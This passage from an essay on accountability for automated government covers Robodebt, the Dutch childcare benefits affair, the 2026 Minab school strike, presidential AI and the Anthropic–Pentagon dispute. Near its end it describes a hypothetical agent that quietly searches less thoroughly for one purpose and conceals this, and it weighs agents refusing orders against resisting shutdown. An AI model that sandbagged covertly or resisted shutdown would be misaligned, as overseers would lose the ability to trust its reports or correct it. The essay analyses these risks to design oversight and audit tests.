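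The tax authority applied this rule to people it already suspected of fraud. In 2014 an anti-fraud team became suspicious of a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, before knowing whether any of the parents had done anything wrong. They asked for documents without making clear what was missing, then demanded repayment. They investigated the clients of other agencies in much the same way. They also refused payment plans to many parents whom they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

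The Dutch tax authority used a learned risk model to select applications for officials to check, though popular accounts often blame a machine for wrongly accusing families of fraud. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an opinion article about the UAE's plans for AI agents, write that a "self-learning system" wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families in 2021. The accusations were made years before 2021, which was when the government fell. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

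The model therefore unfairly helped decide whom officials looked at. But it didn't stop the Eindhoven families' benefits, because officials had singled them out through their childminding agency, and it didn't turn a missing €200 into a €10,000 debt. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised a harsh law, officials who treated whole groups as fraudsters, ministers and members of parliament who had wanted toughness, and judges who had let it all stand. Ranchordas (2024) makes a related point in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*. In both this affair and Robodebt, governments pursued thousands of people as potential fraudsters though they had never intended to cheat, and neither system made enough allowance for mistakes on forms.

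The warnings had again come early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote to her managers that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. They didn't follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing their cases. From 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, gradually forced the tax authority to release more information. The highest administrative court gave up its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019.

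Dutch politicians faced more visible consequences than Australian ones. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and Mark Rutte's whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. Ministers rarely resign now over what their officials did. The consequences were milder than they sound, though, because an election was due in two months anyway and most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the most seats and he became prime minister again. Public prosecutors had already decided not to open a criminal investigation, partly because they could not prosecute the tax authority, which is part of the state.

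Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. It expected about 26,000 victims, but nearly 70,000 parents applied and officials accepted more than 40,000. To recover losses above €30,000, parents whom the state had ruined over missing paperwork had to document those losses in a further procedure, and thousands were still waiting in 2025. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024, more than seven years after her memo.

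### Who noticed, and how late

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | July 2015 | 2014, for the Eindhoven families |
| Government lawyers object | Late 2014 | March 2017 |
| Ombudsman reports | April 2017, without calling the scheme unlawful | August 2017, recommending compensation |
| Press takes it up | Around the end of 2016 | From 2018 |
| Courts change the outcome | November 2019 | October 2019 |
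| Full public inquiry reports | July 2023 | December 2020 |

No single mechanism corrected both failures. A court case ended Robodebt. In the Netherlands, judges upheld the harsh rule for years, and journalists and members of parliament did most to expose it. Both countries' ombudsmen had looked into the problem by the summer of 2017, but neither could order the government to stop, and Wilson had misled the Australian ombudsman.

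In both countries, government lawyers saw the problem long before any outsider could prove it. Their advice went to managers who could act on it only by abandoning a policy or admitting a mistake. A legislature could require departments to send an outside auditor, within say 30 days, any legal advice that an automated scheme is unlawful. If this rule had existed in 2014, Australia's auditor-general might have read the advice before the first debt notice went out.

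The two affairs support Schmitz and Bryson more than Matthias. Investigators could trace the harm to people who had written, approved or defended a rule. The Australian government alone handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The years it took to obtain evidence about who did what were a bigger obstacle than a lack of evidence, and by then officials had left and governments had changed. Neither affair fully tests Matthias's argument, since Robodebt's software didn't learn and the Dutch model only selected cases.

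### The school in Minab

An unresolved case from 2026 involves newer technology and a much graver use of public power. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly.

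The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to help staff find, rank and assign targets. It also runs Anthropic's language model Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for striking them.

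Most of what is known about the mistake comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded that entry into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

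The officials also said there were fewer chances to catch the error. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths by roughly 90%, which left one person out of ten at the command that carried out the strike. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

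Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for signs that a target should be disqualified, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. That suggests somebody could have asked for the feature earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

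Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, The Next Web). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated company policy, because "a human makes the final decision". He also said the company cannot see how the military uses its models (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). The principle he defended leaves the decision to a person, but he could not know whether that person had the time and information to make it properly.

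*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself. Former military officials have blamed people for failing to update the database. That is probably right, but "people" includes everyone from the analyst who used the wrong system to the leaders who demanded so many targets so quickly. An officer who approved the target after a few minutes would make a convenient crumple zone, taking the blame for all of them and for both companies.

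Others have begun to judge the United States without its cooperation. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report isn't binding. By then the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months, the officials told the Los Angeles Times.

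More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. It had not publicly accepted responsibility, named anyone who approved the target or explained what Maven had shown them.

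## Obedience to officeholders and answerability to the public

Nothing published about the Minab strike suggests that Maven disobeyed an order. Officers could reject any target on its list, and they worked under a defence secretary whom the president can dismiss. Yet the parents in Minab and the members of Congress who asked about the strike still have no explanation.

A government can fully control a system and still not answer to the public for it. It could install most of the safeguards described so far, such as complete logs, a working off switch and a named official for every update, but let only ministers use them. The UAE's control tower would fit that description if nobody outside the government could see its logs. An obedient system may make officeholders less answerable, because a minister who wants something improper done needs fewer people to help.

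Suppose a minister facing an election tells the benefits office to delay claims from districts that vote for the opposition. Without automation, the office needs 48 people to decide its claims, and all of them would see the instruction. If each independently had a 5% chance of telling a journalist or an auditor, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. If only five people could see the instruction, the chance would be 23%, and with a single engineer it would be 5%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ from these figures, but an automated office has far fewer potential witnesses.

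### A president's preferences in every office

In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could remove the main practical limit on presidential power. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president controls everything the executive branch does. The Supreme Court moved closer to that theory in *Slaughter*, eight months after the lecture. But legal authority over nearly three million employees is hard to use, because officials misread instructions, delay them or never hear of them. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

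Rozenshtein imagines a language model, which he calls TrumpGPT, trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would check every memo and recommendation with it. A president can personally follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could produce a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct the wrong ones.

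His other four mechanisms expand what a president can do. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make emergencies almost permanent, and judges tend to defer to presidents in emergencies. Automated surveillance could let agencies punish every breach of a rule. Personalised government messages could drown out critics, since the First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself says. In national security, the systems would be classified and even their operators couldn't explain them, and some would act before anyone could intervene.

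Full enforcement is dangerous because legislators set penalties expecting agencies to overlook most minor breaches. If officials catch one breach in 50 and the fine is $1,000, a breach costs $20 on average. A system that catches every breach raises the average to $1,000 without any vote in Congress. The danger is easy to miss because enforcing the law sounds like a president's job.

Rozenshtein says all this is possible with existing tools or will be within a few years. He has weaker evidence that anyone has tried it. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to describe what they had done that week. According to his lecture, DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. When Jack Goldsmith later interviewed him in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein said he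 was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubted that the government could build such a system within three to five years, or that a model could predict a president who changes his mind. Rozenshtein replied that the system only has to represent the president better than human subordinates do, and that it would matter most in routine decisions that no political appointee watches. A model could score every asylum application, he said, and the White House could adjust the model until nobody qualified or everybody did. Because the White House would need to control only one number, this is a more realistic danger than a machine that imitates the president's thinking.

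Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, replies in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that the greater risk comes from information flowing up to the president. He expects presidents to have their own AI model, with separate agents for subjects such as defence and finance, each drawing on secret and public data. In his example, Kennedy consults such a model alongside his human advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which the president isn't legally bound to follow.

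Some limits would remain. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and a president can't delegate certain acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it saved the president's questions and its own answers. This requirement would be useful but slow to inform the public, which generally can't request presidential records until five years after an administration ends. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber. If the same president also used Rozenshtein's model to direct the agencies, people would have few chances to disagree.

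### Officials who refuse, leak and delay

Presidents now depend on people who may refuse orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out that the law protects officials who refuse to break it, and that those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Other officials talk to the press. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI agent designed to obey and keep secrets would neither refuse nor leak. If it acted online, its victims might not know a government had sent it.

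Leaks still matter, as the anonymous officials who described the mistake in Minab showed.

Officials' objections are an unreliable safeguard against bad policy. Officials often go along with it, as many did in the robodebt and Dutch childcare affairs, and managers can ignore the few who object. Even so, an office that replaces its staff with software loses that safeguard and needs another.

Officials can also obstruct policies that voters have chosen. "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't," Goldsmith told Rozenshtein. Suppose a party wins an election after promising benefits to part-time students, and clerks who dislike the policy delay the students' claims. The students can't tell that anyone is holding up their money. A program that applied the new rule from the first day would serve democracy better.

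Rozenshtein answers that people should imagine a president they oppose holding this power. He thinks Congress, the president and the civil service may together express the public's will better than the president alone, and suggests that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug". Friction in general is hard to defend, because it slows lawful reforms as much as abuses. The clerks should pay the students, because the law now requires it, but should refuse to delay claims from opposition districts, because no law allows a minister to punish people for how their neighbours vote.

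### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building a similar distinction into AI agents. An agent would refuse to act illegally even if the person instructing it would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others, such as employees, remain responsible for breaking the law under orders, so an employer can't escape responsibility for a harm by having someone else cause it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them public power.

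*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many areas of law depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to software. Somebody also has to decide what the law requires of an AI agent, and no interpreter is ideal. If the developer decides, a private company determines what a government may do. If the agent follows the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, the president's appointees can declare an order lawful. Judges have a better claim to decide, but they usually rule after the agent has acted. If the agent interprets the law itself, it may reach an interpretation that nobody can explain.

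Even a fairly accurate agent would often refuse wrongly, because most instructions are lawful. Suppose officials give it 10,000 instructions a year, ten of them unlawful. If it refused nine of those ten and 1% of the lawful ones, about 100 of its 109 refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon get used to overriding it.

German civil service law has a procedure for doubtful orders that designers of AI agents could borrow. A civil servant who thinks an order is unlawful must tell their superior and, if the superior insists, go one level higher. If that person confirms the order, the civil servant must carry it out and no longer bears responsibility for it, unless the order violates human dignity or the civil servant can recognise it as an offence. An AI agent could refuse outright only when an order plainly breaks a criminal law or a court ruling. For other doubtful orders, it would wait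 until a named official had confirmed the order in writing, with a copy to an outside auditor. The official would then answer for the decision and couldn't claim that nobody had raised a doubt.

Letting an agent refuse orders can also conflict with being able to stop it. Suppose the director orders the agent that pays benefits to stop, and its legal analysis indicates that stopping would deny people money they are owed. If it keeps paying, the director has lost control of it, perhaps because it has misread the statute. An agent should therefore be able to decline a task but never to resist a shutdown. The duty to keep paying belongs to the office, so the office needs another way to pay people when the agent is stopped.

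This solution leaves a gap because a minister whose agent refuses an order can switch it off and install one that obeys. Investigators can't question a deleted program about the order as they could a dismissed clerk. The law should require the office to keep the old version and the record of its refusal, and an outside inspector should test the replacement before the office uses it.

### Stronger courts and legislatures

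An auditor's copy of a disputed order is little use unless a court or legislature can act on it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether designers could make government AI report abuses to Congress and answer its subpoenas automatically. Another AI system might audit the government's AI without revealing secrets. AI could also help legislators draft a response quickly and give judges more technical expertise. Judges often defer to the executive because it knows more, so with that expertise they might have less reason to defer.

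Rozenshtein suggests creating an independent inspector general for AI, with access to classified systems, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Congress could also require its own approval before agencies use the most capable systems, and make emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He concedes that a president could veto such laws or interpret them narrowly, and that secrecy rules could keep the systems hidden.

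Better tools can't make up for missing information. The Democrats who asked about Minab knew what they wanted to find out, but as the House minority they couldn't issue a subpoena, and an AI assistant can't analyse documents that the Pentagon withholds. A right of access that doesn't depend on the majority party would probably help more than better tools. In the benefits office, the law could require the system to send the auditor every change to the program's instructions on the same day. The auditor would then see the minister's order to delay claims from opposition districts, even if no clerk leaked it.

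### When a supplier sets the limits

Private companies can also restrict how a government uses their AI. Anthropic's terms for the US defence department banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it told the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

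Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency production powers to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The missiles hit the school in Minab the next day, 28 February.

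The government's main argument was democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The department also considered the limits unnecessary. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said the company had suggested that the department call it in real time if it needed an exception. Waiting for the company's approval would be impractical for a commander in the middle of an operation.

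Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government can simply not buy a product it dislikes.

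Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed its chief executive about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

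On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in Washington covers "any person" and doesn't require hostile intent. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered permitted. They wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

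The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

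The government is right that a company's executives don't answer to voters for how a war is fought. But if the government can punish a supplier for insisting on a contract term, other suppliers may hesitate to raise safety problems. The government could have bought from another supplier instead of punishing this one, but that wouldn't have settled who should set the limits.

A contract is a weak way to impose these limits. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so it would struggle to detect a breach, and the department can turn to a supplier with looser terms. Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to supply its model with no restrictions. OpenAI announced limits much like Anthropic's, but its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or department policy already requires human control, and Hegseth can change that policy. If Congress put the limits in a statute, they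 would bind every supplier and every defence secretary, and voters could judge the legislators who wrote them. A statute would also address Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date.

### Open and covert refusal

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her point about honesty applies to software and officials too. Because the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two limits, it could argue about them or look for another supplier, which it couldn't have done if nobody had disclosed them.

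An AI agent could hide its resistance in the same way. Suppose the benefits office gives an agent difficult test claims and asks it to find the errors in them. The agent finds 16% of the errors when the office says the aim is to recover overpayments, but only 10%, in equally difficult claims, when the aim is to pay people the office wrongly refused. Its report doesn't mention that it searched less thoroughly the second time.

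A manager could easily overlook a gap like that and conclude that there were few wrong refusals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, the office would need to test the agent on about 490 errors under each description of the task.

When an agent refuses openly, an official can correct a misunderstanding, overrule the agent or give the work to someone else, and a court can later decide who was right. If the agent hides its objection and does the job badly, nobody knows there is a disagreement to settle, even if the objection was good. The same happens when the clerks leave the students' claims at the bottom of the pile.

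The office's contract with the supplier could require the agent to log every task it declines as a refusal, with the reason. Before the office used a new version, an auditor would give it the same tasks under different descriptions and compare the results. The contract would bar the office from using any version that did noticeably worse under one description without recording a refusal.
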